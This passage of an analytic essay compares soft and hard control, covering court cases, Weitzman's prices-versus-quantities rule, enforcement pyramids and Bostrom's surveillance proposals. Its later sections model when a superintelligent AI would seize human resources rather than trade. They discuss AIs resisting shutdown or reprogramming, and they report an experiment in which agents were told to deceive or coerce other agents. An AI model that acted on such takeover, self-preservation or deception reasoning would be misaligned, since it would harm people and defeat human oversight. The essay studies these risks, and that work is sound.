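*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a regulator with much more direct power, Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that supervises banks and insurers. After a mass shooting at a Florida school in 2018, she publicly urged those companies to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA claimed that she had privately told Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

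The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these claims, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try hard to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use state power to punish or suppress its speech. The Court asked whether someone could reasonably understand Vullo's conduct, taken as a whole, as a threat of government action for that purpose. Lower courts had developed four questions to help answer this, and the Court treated them as a useful guide:

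- What words and tone did the official use?
- Does the official have power over the person who received the message?
- Did that person take it as a threat?
- Did the message refer to harmful consequences?

Whether advice amounts to control can depend more on the speaker's power than on the tone. Even a polite letter can be a threat if the sender can take away a company's licence. Someone without such power may only be persuading, even in an angry speech. The commission in Rhode Island had little formal power of its own, but its references to prosecutors and police made up for that.

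Vullo's alleged proposal to Lloyd's is harder to classify by the philosophers' tests for coercion. If the violations were real and she would normally have pursued them, her proposal to overlook them was an offer rather than a threat. The Court didn't need to decide which it was, because it held that either could be coercive. That seems sensible for a regulator, who can usually find some violation to overlook. The NRA won the argument but didn't get damages from Vullo. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

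The constitutional rule restrains governments and protects speech, so it wouldn't stop the supplier in the testing example from mixing advice with threats. Suppose the supplier recommends a safety test to firm 90 and also decides each month which firms get scarce machines. The firm may pay $90,000 for the test to avoid losing machines, even though the supplier never mentions them and doesn't intend to withhold them. A supplier that wanted firms to feel free to decline its advice could promise in the contract not to consider whether they followed it when allocating machines, and let an outsider check.

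## Which aims cannot be reached without a hard limit?

Under soft control, some firms in the testing example still release untested systems. About 98 of the 100 did so after honest advice, and 20 did under the charge of $80,500. The supplier can accept this if each untested system does only a little harm and if the supplier has estimated the firms' costs correctly.

### Fixing the price or fixing the number

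A charge equal to the harm is efficient, but the supplier still has to guess how many firms will test. Suppose every test costs twice what the supplier expected. Firm 40 still tests, at a cost of $80,000, but firm 41 would have to spend $82,000, so it pays the charge instead. The supplier gets 40 tests instead of the 80 it expected. If it had required the 80 firms with the cheapest tests to run them, it would have got all 80, at twice the expected cost.

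Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each extra untested system does. It might be $80,500, as before. Or it might be $80,500 for each of the first 20 and $1 million for each one after that, perhaps because emergency teams can deal with only 20 failures at once.

| | Charge (40 tests) | Order (80 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of tests | $1.64 million | $6.48 million |
| Tests plus harm, if harm is constant | $6.47 million | $8.09 million |
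| Tests plus harm, if harm jumps after 20 | $43.25 million | $8.09 million |

If harm is constant, the charge does better than the order, because the 40 tests it failed to bring about would have cost more than the harm they prevented. The order is even slightly worse than no control, which would cost $8.05 million. But if harm jumps after the 20th release, the charge fails badly.

The general rule comes from the American economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He pointed out that a controller who knew everything could get the same result with a price or an order, since every price has a matching quantity. When the controller is unsure about costs, the expected advantage of the price is approximately:

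Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² measures the likely error in the controller's estimate of the cost of one more test. C″ is how fast that cost rises from one test to the next. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more test changes, and is negative when the benefit falls. If Δ is negative, fixing the quantity is better.

Suppose each test costs $1,000 more than the one before, and the cost estimate is typically off by $10,000. A charge will miss the intended number by about ten tests. If every test does the same amount of good, B″ is zero and the charge is better by $50,000 on average. If each test does $5,000 less good than the one before, missing by ten matters much more, and fixing the number is better by $200,000 on average. Uncertainty about the harm drops out of the formula because it worsens the results of both methods equally, at least when it is unrelated to the error about costs.

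Weitzman's example of when to set a quantity rather than a price is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes is inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But the alternative is to offer a price and hope that airlines supply the right number of planes.

The doubling in the testing example is an error that all the firms share. If the supplier had overestimated some firms' costs and underestimated others', the errors would have partly cancelled out, and the charge would still have led the firms that could test most cheaply to do the testing. Weitzman found that prices do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently.

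The tradable permits described earlier combine the two methods. If the supplier issues 20 permits and costs then double, the price of a permit rises to about $161,000, but there are still only 20 untested releases. Trading works less well when the releases differ in what they put at risk. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't close substitutes.

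### When one holdout is enough

If harm rises steeply with each additional harmful act, that is a reason to fix the number allowed, but the right number may still be 20. For some dangers, the right number is close to zero. Suppose each untested release has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. With n releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Untested releases | Chance of a catastrophe |
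|---|---|
| 100 (no control) | 63% |
| 60 (the charge, if costs double) | 45% |
| 20 (the charge as planned) | 18% |
| 1 | 1% |

Getting 80 out of 100 reluctant firms to comply is a very good result for soft control, but here the other 20 still leave an 18% chance of catastrophe. Keeping the total risk at 1% allows only one untested release. The aim of Stockholm's toll was much easier to reach, because each car it removed made the streets a little better and no single remaining driver could undo the gain.

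A high enough price would still work on firms that care about money, so this isn't quite Weitzman's case. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the expected harm from one more untested release is between $3.7 million and $10 million, depending on how many other untested releases there are. A charge of that size would get all 100 firms to test, because the most expensive test costs $100,000. But it wouldn't work on anyone who doesn't respond to costs. A firm close to bankruptcy may gamble on one big release, and a firm that refuses to pay the charge will release its system anyway unless somebody stops it.

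A holdout doesn't have to be reckless, either. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that when many people can each take an unwise action alone, somebody almost certainly will, even if they all mean well. If each of 100 careful firms has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that its own system needs no test, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 99.4%.

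The calculation also assumes that each system's risk is independent. If every untested system instead shares a single flaw, and that flaw has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, the total risk is 1% whether there are 100 untested releases or one. That is much lower than the total for 100 independent risks, but partial compliance does not reduce it.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it. Punishment can't deter them, however certain they are to be caught. He also estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere across five orders of magnitude, say from 1 to 100,000, halving the group covers only 0.3 of an order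 of magnitude, or 6% of the range.

Even dangerous pollution is different, because emissions build up slowly, the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and Bostrom accepts that a few may escape. Soft control therefore suits harms that accumulate, but it works badly when a single holdout could cause the harm.

A ban doesn't necessarily solve the second problem, because if five firms evade it, the chance of a catastrophe is still 4.9%. Like a price, a ban backed by fines relies on deterrence, so it fails against the same people. For these dangers, a hard limit has to mean physically preventing the act, or at least catching it before it is complete.

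### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Most regulators face less extreme problems and mix soft and hard methods. The best-known way of doing so comes from Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), who proposed an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and moves up to harsher measures only if the firm doesn't respond. For the supplier, the levels might be:

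1. Explain why testing matters and offer help with it.
2. Send a written warning.
3. Add a surcharge to the bill.
4. Suspend the firm's machines for a month.
5. Cut the firm off for good.

A firm that starts testing at any level goes back to the base. Game theorists call this pattern tit for tat.

Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, called the idea the "Benign Big Gun". A regulator can rely on gentle persuasion if it has a severe sanction and a range of milder ones behind it. The milder ones matter because firms may not believe the regulator will use the most severe. A supplier that loses $30,000 a year for each customer it cuts off probably won't cut one off over a single late test, but it might well add a surcharge.

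In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), Braithwaite applied the pyramid to tax authorities. He argued that taxpayers know coercion exists but generally comply with persuasion and education, provided they see the authority as legitimate.

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the pyramid as arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement, but its influence isn't evidence that it works. John Braithwaite, one of the model's inventors, lists several studies in its favour on his website, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime. Because he chose the studies, the list is a poor guide to the results as a whole.

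Some regulators have succeeded by reversing the order of the enforcement pyramid. *Responsive regulation (3)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) describes officials who enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first and relaxed once they knew how firms behaved and which ones were willing to comply. This supports responding to what firms do, but not starting gently. Responding also takes staff, and *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) discusses a government department that deployed its people so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections.

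A more basic limit of the pyramid is that the regulator learns persuasion has failed only when a firm breaks the rule, and only then moves up a level. This works if the first violation is a late form or a small spill, but if it could be a catastrophe, the harm may be done before the regulator can move up. The upside-down version suits such cases better because it begins with prevention and relaxes only for firms that have earned it.

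### Is compliance under a backstop still soft?

Whether the control is soft depends on what triggers the backstop. Suppose the supplier cuts off only firms that release untested systems and then refuse to pay the surcharge. Firm 90 can pay its $80,500 and carry on, so the control is soft even though it is backed by force, as Hale argued ordinary prices are.

Now suppose the supplier cuts off every firm that keeps releasing untested systems, however much the firm pays. Firm 90 tests only because it expects to lose its machines otherwise, so it is responding to the threat of a ban, and the surcharge is a step toward that ban. Firm 10 may have started testing after the first friendly letter, and would have tested under the surcharge alone, so the ban didn't change what it did.

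Most enforcement pyramids are a gentle way of enforcing a rule that people don't have the option of breaking. The gentleness still matters, because a regulator that persuades 95 firms and punishes five does less damage than one that punishes 100. But it would be misleading to count all 95 as evidence that persuasion works, since some may have complied only to avoid punishment. The only reliable way to find out would be to remove the threat of punishment and see which firms still comply, which a regulator worried about catastrophes can't risk.

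By Nozick's test, a tax authority doesn't coerce someone who would have paid anyway. By Anderson's, it coerces everybody.

### Two designs for a supreme authority

A limit that has to hold everywhere needs an authority that can enforce it everywhere. Two writers have sketched very different designs for such an authority.

The singleton described in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) has two main powers, to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom suggested that a machine in this role might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. It would maintain a few hard limits and leave people to pursue their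 own goals within them.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a much more visible form of control. A machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes would keep technology under control until people work out how to create something more powerful safely.

| | Bostrom's subtle enforcer | Goertzel's AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | A few background conditions | Blocking dangerous technology; ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity |
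| Means | Not specified | Worldwide surveillance and a very large force of robots |
| Duration | Possibly permanent | At most 200 years |
| Protection for people | Depends on what kind of singleton it is | A strong inhibition against acts that most people would oppose if they knew about them |

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets smaller groups do greater damage, and that humans are getting worse at keeping track of it. He also thought building the Nanny would be much easier than building a vastly more intelligent machine that stayed friendly. He didn't much like his own idea and compared it to government, which he found offensive but necessary. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes him as openly against regulating human-level AI, so he may no longer favour it.

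Goertzel's design has some obvious gaps. He admitted that the machine might misinterpret its goals, so he added the goal of listening to thoughtful people who told it that it had. He admitted that it might misinterpret that goal too. The 200-year limit has a similar weakness, because nobody would be strong enough to make the Nanny leave.

Bostrom worried more that a bad singleton could be permanent. People can leave a badly run country, or the country can copy a neighbour that does better. Under a singleton there is no other country to move to or copy, and better surveillance might let it last forever.

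The subtle enforcer looks far more attractive than the Nanny, partly because Bostrom didn't explain how it would find people who break its rules. Goertzel's Nanny would find them through surveillance. An authority with only a few prohibitions may still need to watch people closely to enforce them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Fourteen years later, Bostrom argued that enforcing a short list of prohibitions might require watching everybody. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

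His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He describes the present world as having little power to stop individuals before they act, little power to make states cooperate, and actors with widely varied motives.

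Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, no punishment or payment would be enough to stop them all. States would have to intercept every attempt, so they would need to see people preparing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, with computers monitoring the recordings and officials checking them. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

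He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't recommend the tags. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of such powers because, in his view, people already know them well.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson, who otherwise admires Bostrom's work, objected to that omission. He argued that if we look for new reasons to want more government, we should look equally hard for new reasons to want less. He also hadn't seen any data showing that small groups are becoming deadlier. One comparison he cited found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams. This is a good reply to people who claim that the trend is already under way, but it is weaker against Bostrom, whose argument requires only one bad discovery.

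Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* warns that surveillance could create more people who want destruction. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after a totalitarian regime ruins her life. If surveillance stopped half of all attacks but doubled the number of attackers, it would achieve nothing. If it stopped 99% of attacks, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore much stronger against systems that miss many attacks than against the nearly perfect one that Bostrom describes. A novel is also weak evidence for how large the effect would be. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones.

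### Can a short list of prohibitions stay short?

Bostrom's argument supports prohibiting only acts that almost everyone opposes, such as destroying a city, not unpopular opinions or unusual ways of life. But his story about easily made nuclear weapons shows how one prohibition can lead to others. To stop people from making the bomb, the government first bans research in nuclear physics. When that fails, it bans glass and confiscates batteries. Then it has to search homes and pay informers to find what people have hidden.

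A real proposal for AI has a milder version of this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping anyone from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing. To enforce that one rule, it outlines eleven mechanisms, including limits built into chips, a global register of computing equipment, identity checks on buyers and controls on production.

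The threshold would also have to fall over time, because better methods let developers train equally capable systems with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, the threshold after ten years would be about a thousandth of the original, and the rule would apply to far more people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone could police global limits on AI without surveillance of all its uses.

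Hobson and Corry (2023) identify a different pressure in *Existential security*: an authority charged with preventing risks can keep finding more to prevent. A threat is something specific, such as an army on the border, but a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm, and almost anything can be one. The authority also gets to decide what counts as humanity's interest, and it could go further than even its founders wanted.

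Powers built for one purpose are useful for others too. Bostrom suggests that his surveillance system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That benefit would also give officials a reason to use the system every day. He considers building it in advance and keeping it on standby, but admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is dangerous even if nobody intends to activate it. One safeguard would be to design the system so that it operates only when several independent parties agree, and so that officials see only the information they need. It is hard to say whether a frightened government would keep those limits in place.

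The best reason for optimism is that some dangerous acts depend on something scarce. Nuclear bombs need rare materials, so governments have kept them to nine states without monitoring everyone's home. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. The largest AI training runs similarly depend on specialised chips, so a limit on those runs could leave most people alone for now. The limit will be much harder to keep narrow if an ordinary office can eventually do the same training.

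*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how little intervention would be enough to keep the world stable. It adds that, if a US national project succeeded, people could leave the question to future superintelligent systems. People who did so would be handing over power before they knew how much the task required.

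## Would a far more powerful AI choose trade and persuasion over force?

A superintelligent system that nobody could overrule might get what it wanted from people by paying them, persuading them or taking it. If it cared only about its own aims, it would choose whichever method best served those aims.

### Trade or seizure

Suppose trading with people is worth 30 a year to the AI, after it has paid for what it buys. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, trading forever is worth 30/0.05, or 600, today. Seizing everything people own would bring it 400 at once. If those resources produce nothing more without people, the AI does better by trading. But if it can run the mines and power stations itself and get 25 a year from them, seizure is worth 400 + 25/0.05, or 900, which is more than trade.

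More generally, let g be the yearly gain from trade, S the stock the AI could seize, y what that stock would yield each year without people, F the cost of using force and r the discount rate. Trade is better when g/r is greater than S + y/r − F, which is the same as:

g − y > r(S − F)

The left side is what the AI loses each year by having nobody to trade with. The right side is the yearly return on what it seizes, minus the cost of seizing it.

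| Yearly yield without people | Value of seizure before the cost of force | Cost of force that makes trade better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | None needed |
| 10 | 600 | Any |
| 25 | 900 | More than 300 |
| 40 | 1,200 | More than 600 |

Using force can damage the things the AI wants, and the AI might lose. Suppose trade would bring it 600 and a successful seizure 900, but a failed seizure would leave it with nothing. Seizure is then attractive only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. This risk offers protection against an AI of moderate power, but the protection weakens as the AI gets stronger.

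Whether patience would lead an AI to trade depends on y, the amount the seized resources yield each year. People sometimes argue that it would, because an AI could live for a very long time and would therefore be patient. If y is 0, the AI trades as long as its discount rate is below 7.5%. If y is 25, the rate has to be below 1.25%. If y is 40, seizure gives the AI more every year as well as the initial 400, so patience only strengthens the case for seizure.

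The AI's choice also depends on what it expects people to do. If it thinks there is a 5% chance each year that they will shut it down, and that seizing power would remove this danger, trade is worth only about 285 to it. It would then prefer to take the 400, even if the resources yielded nothing afterwards. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar problem, in which people can trust the AI or move against it first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Mutual trust is stable only if the AI would gain less from fighting than from cooperating. Otherwise people have a strong reason to attack first, and an AI that expects an attack has more reason to fight.

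### Thompson's three restraints

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) tries to show that even a very powerful, selfish AI would usually restrain itself. The paper's example is an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish and looks for other restraints.

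One is competition. If several equally strong AIs each control a territory, people who lose everything to one can move their production to another. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year after people have left, and T what it gets every year if it takes little enough that they stay. With δ as the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, it takes less when:

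δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, the AI holds back as long as δ is at least 0.75. An AI that discounted the future at 5% a year would easily meet this condition.

Another restraint applies when there is only one AI and people cannot leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce. People who lose everything have little reason to produce much next year, so a patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything. The same formula applies, but s is now low because people have stopped working hard, not because they have left.

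In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. The AI pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as what it would gain by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere.

| Restraint | What a patient AI does | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
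| Rival AIs | Takes some output | People can move their production, a rival takes less, and the AIs don't collude |
| A monopolist's stake | Taxes output | The AI wants future output, and people produce more when they keep some |
| Withheld output | Pays in advance | The AI can't make people work by force |

Thompson regards the last case as the worst for people, even though it is the only one of the three in which the AI pays them. In the other two the AI never trades, because Thompson assumes that it gains more by taking than by trading, even after people flee or stop working and leave it less to take. An AI that takes 40% of everybody's zinc is more restrained than one that takes it all, but it is still using force.

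The restraint can also allow terrible treatment. Thompson accepts that slavery fits the monopoly case, and argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased output. By the same logic, the AI would neglect anyone who cost more to keep than they produced, such as most old people. A more hopeful possibility is that the AI would commit to a maximum tax rate to encourage people to invest, much as a supplier might fix its rent. Rulers have sometimes done this, but people would have little reason to trust such a promise from an AI that nobody could punish.

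Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI is impatient. This leaves out the most important condition, that the AI needs something from people. In every version of the formula, the difference between T and s comes from human work. If machines could mine the zinc just as well, the AI would lose nothing by driving people away.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, and suggests that people could pay it to do less damage. But it is hard to see what they would pay with if the AI needed nothing from them.

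### Contract rights for AIs

Thompson's AI has no legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AIs some rights would make people safer. They are concerned with systems that are at least as capable as humans, pursue their own long-term goals and are "misaligned", meaning those goals differ from what people want.

Under present law, a far more powerful AI would be its developer's property. If the AI shared 40% of the developer's goals, the developer would want to replace it with one that shared 80%, so the AI would have a strong reason to resist being turned off or reprogrammed. Its resistance would give people a stronger reason to act against it. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

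Some invented numbers show how trade could change this. Each entry is the payoff to the side making the choice:

| Choice | If the other side is peaceful | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 | 1 |
| Stay peaceful, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Stay peaceful, with trade | 5 | 0 |

Without trade, attacking is better whatever the other side does. With trade, staying peaceful is better if the other side does too, but attacking is still better if the other side attacks. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these numbers, each side stays peaceful only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If peace with trade were worth 13 instead of 5, a 10% chance of the other side staying peaceful would be enough.

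Salib and Goldstein consider two simpler legal changes and reject both. Threatening AIs with punishment adds little if they already expect people to turn them off. A right not to be arbitrarily shut down benefits AIs only at people's expense, and people could withdraw it when it became inconvenient. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, adds that a slight change in the balance of power could end a peace that depended on such promises.

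So they propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and often have aims that their customers don't share. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the destroyed side couldn't sue. But courts could enforce billions of ordinary bargains, such as giving an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each one would leave both sides better off and give them more to lose from a war. It would also be easier to impose legal duties on an AI with property, because a court could take that property away.

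Another argument for bringing AIs into the legal system is that they could get rich without breaking the law. A very skilled AI could earn very high wages, while a plan to seize power might fail or leak. AIs might also want to protect property rights in general. Workers in their twenties could overpower pensioners, yet they mostly leave pensioners' savings alone, partly because they expect to be old themselves. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have a similar reason not to set a precedent that the strong may rob the weak.

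One objection is that a single thief hardly affects the norm against stealing, so each AI might steal before the others did. The reply is that courts and police deal with single thieves, and the norm matters when a whole group considers robbing another. That seems right as long as the courts can control the thief. A more serious problem is that the AIs might learn to build successors that reliably shared their goals. They would then have nothing to fear from newer models, and only people would still need the norm.

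Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are "not a panacea". The proposal works best while courts, or other AIs, can still make a powerful AI keep its promises. *Welcome New Players*, from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, proposes a society of many specialised AIs that trade with people and hold one another in check, much as the branches of the US government are supposed to. It acknowledges that voluntary dealing could break down if one system grew so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger. If a single system took complete control, nobody would be left to enforce the contracts.

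### What comparative advantage leaves out

These hopes depend on people having something to sell. Those who think they always will usually cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI wants to find prime numbers. In an hour it can find 1,000 primes or make 10 repairs to its machines, so each repair it makes means finding 100 fewer primes. A person can't find any primes the AI doesn't already know, but can make one repair an hour. The AI gains by hiring the person for a repair if what it gives in return takes less time to provide than finding 100 primes. For example, it might grow food for the person in the time it takes to find 50 primes, and both would be better off.

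The principle compares trading with not dealing with each other at all, and leaves out robbery. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a rational agent trades only if it expects to gain more that way than by coercion. They made the point in connection with a mathematical model, introduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), of why AIs with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. People took orangutans' forests without trading with them, even though orangutans can do some things better than people can.

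The Foresight Institute responds that people never had a framework for dealing voluntarily with animals, but can build one with AIs. Animals are an imperfect comparison because they can't sign contracts. The European conquest of the Americas is a more worrying one, because Europeans could buy large areas of land with a few manufactured goods, and sometimes did, but often took it by force.

A second problem is that an AI can copy itself. *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* builds on the proposal for AI contract rights and argues that a superintelligent AI would keep people to do the jobs least worth its time. A reader replied by imagining a desert island with just enough food for two. Two people there would have good reason to cooperate. But if one of them were an alien that could split into two copies and worked better than the human, it would gain by killing the human and giving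 the human's food to its copy.

In the repair example, suppose the energy and land that support one person could instead run another copy of the AI. The person makes one repair an hour and the copy would make 10, so the AI gives up nine repairs an hour by keeping the person. The essay argued in response that the alien would attack only if it was sure of winning without serious injury, but accepted that a highly superintelligent AI might have nothing to fear.

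The AI might also keep trading and still leave people with too little to live on. If a copy of it can make a repair for 20 cents, nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents to do the same job. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage would benefit both sides, but that wage could be too low to buy food. People who owned land, power stations or shares could live on the income from them, so their safety would depend mostly on whether the AI respected their property.

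### When people agree to bad trades

People could also lose a lot without anyone using force or breaking a contract. The claim that a voluntary trade benefits both sides depends on each side roughly understanding what it is giving up. People make predictable mistakes about this, and a far more intelligent AI could exploit those mistakes.

The AI could profit at other people's expense through trade without lying to them. Suppose half the plots of land in a country are worth 50 and half are worth 150, but the owners can't tell which is which, so they are all willing to sell for 100. The AI can tell, and it buys only the plots worth 150. The owners' estimates are right on average, but every owner who sells loses 50. Owners who understood this would refuse to sell to the AI at 100, but they would then miss out on fair deals too.

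A series of trades can be harmful even if each one looks good when people make it. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives an example with two people and an AI. When the first person has a unit of wealth, they get a benefit of 100 from spending it on the AI's services and 5 from spending it on the second person's. The second person gets 80 from the AI's services and 100 from the first person's. In the equilibrium the paper describes, neither person buys from the AI.

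This is because spending also changes who has the wealth. If the AI keeps whatever it earns, a unit spent on its services never returns to the two people, while a unit they pass back and forth brings them a combined 105 every two rounds. The first person needs a lot of patience, though, because it takes 20 purchases worth 5 each to match the single benefit of 100 from the AI. In a large economy, people would probably take the 100 and leave others to keep wealth in human hands. The result would also be different if the AI spent its income on things that people sell.

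Obvious protections include a waiting period before large sales and a ban on selling things that people can never get back. People could also have their own AI advisers check the terms, although they might come to rely on the advisers too much. A deeper objection is that nobody can reliably identify bad trades without knowing what is good for people, which is a large part of the problem of giving an AI the right values. Trade was supposed to avoid that problem. I think this objection is weaker than it seems, because consumer law bans many bad deals without a complete theory of human welfare. But regulators can do that because they understand loans and used cars about as well as the people who sell them, and they may not understand what a superintelligent AI is selling.

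### An experiment on AI agents

In an early test of how AI systems influence one another, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Inter-Agent Influence*) told one AI agent to make another do what it wanted through persuasion, deception or coercion. They defined persuasion as changing the other agent's mind with arguments, deception as giving it false beliefs, and coercion as threatening it with penalties or imposing them.

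In three of the researchers' five settings, the first agent sought approval for something the second agent had good reason to reject: a business proposal that raised privacy problems, code with a security weakness, or a research report that had to follow a plan registered in advance. In a fourth setting, the two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times with each instruction and 100 times without any. These four settings produced over 52,000 usable conversations.

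| Instruction | Rise in approvals | Won its preferred meeting time | Meeting talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Agents with none of these instructions won their preferred time in only 2.7% of negotiations. Talks involving persuasion or coercion often failed because the first agent turned down a compromise. Coercive agents also had fewer turns to reach a deal, so their measured failure rate is probably too high.

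In the fifth setting, which tested only persuasion, two AI researchers worked side by side and shared a forum. Secretly telling one to redirect the other raised by 21 percentage points the share of runs in which the other changed direction.

To make threats possible, the researchers gave the first agent tools that could cause trouble for the second, or put a named person at risk of financial or reputational harm. Several models threatened in nearly every conversation, while the two Claude models almost never did. Threats made little difference to how often requests were approved. Claude Opus 4.6, which hardly ever threatened when seeking approval, succeeded 18% of the time, about as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened in 98% of its attempts. When the second agent rejected a request after a threat, it usually mentioned the threat and called it irrelevant.

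The instructions didn't separate the methods cleanly. In the approval settings, when the first agent was supposed to persuade honestly, 57% of the conversations contained a false claim. Agents with an instruction could also keep trying after a rejection, whereas the comparison conversations ended with the first decision, so persistence alone may explain some of the rise in approvals.

The study is very weak evidence about an AI far stronger than people. The researchers chose the method, so the results don't show which one an AI would choose itself. Both agents were ordinary 2026 language models, and neither could seize what it wanted. The second agent had a policy to apply and could safely ignore most threats, but people facing a superintelligent AI could not. If anything, the results suggest that deception may tempt such an AI more than threats do, so it could give up force and still deal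 with people dishonestly.

### Self-interest or respect for freedom

All the arguments for trade so far concern an AI that avoids force because doing so benefits it. An AI might instead value people's freedom as an end in itself, and the two kinds of AI could behave the same way for years.

The difference appears when the balance of power changes. In the opening example, the self-interested AI trades because trade is worth 600 to it and seizure only 400, since the seized resources would yield nothing without people. If better robots raise that yield to 25 a year, seizure becomes worth 900 and the AI stops trading, though its goals have not changed. If people become stronger instead, perhaps by developing defences that make seizure worth less than trade, it goes back to trading.

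An AI that values people's freedom has another reason not to seize anything. Suppose it values that freedom at 20 a year, which is worth 400 today. This raises the value of peaceful trade to 1,000, so the AI still trades when seizure is worth 900. But if the yield rises to 35 a year, seizure is worth 1,100 and this AI takes over too. Caring somewhat about freedom gives people a larger margin of safety, but not a guarantee. An AI that refused to take people's freedom, whatever it could gain, would behave the same way at every level of power. People would still depend on its values staying the same and on it understanding correctly what freedom is.

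An AI's good behaviour while people are useful to it doesn't show whether it would use force once it no longer needed them. A convincing test would have to make the AI believe it could safely take over. The test is dangerous if that belief is true, and if it is false, a clever AI may realise it is being tested.

However, the two kinds of AI might differ in what they build. A self-interested AI can gain by making itself independent of people. If it spends 100 on robots that raise the yield without people from zero to 25, seizure is worth 800 to it after subtracting the cost of the robots, compared with 600 from continued trade. An AI that values people's freedom has a reason to spend the same money on helping them stay able to refuse its terms. Building robots would prove little, because they have many innocent uses. But an AI that kept strengthening people's ability to resist it would be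 giving up an advantage that a self-interested AI would want to keep.

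## Is soft control compatible with most human values?

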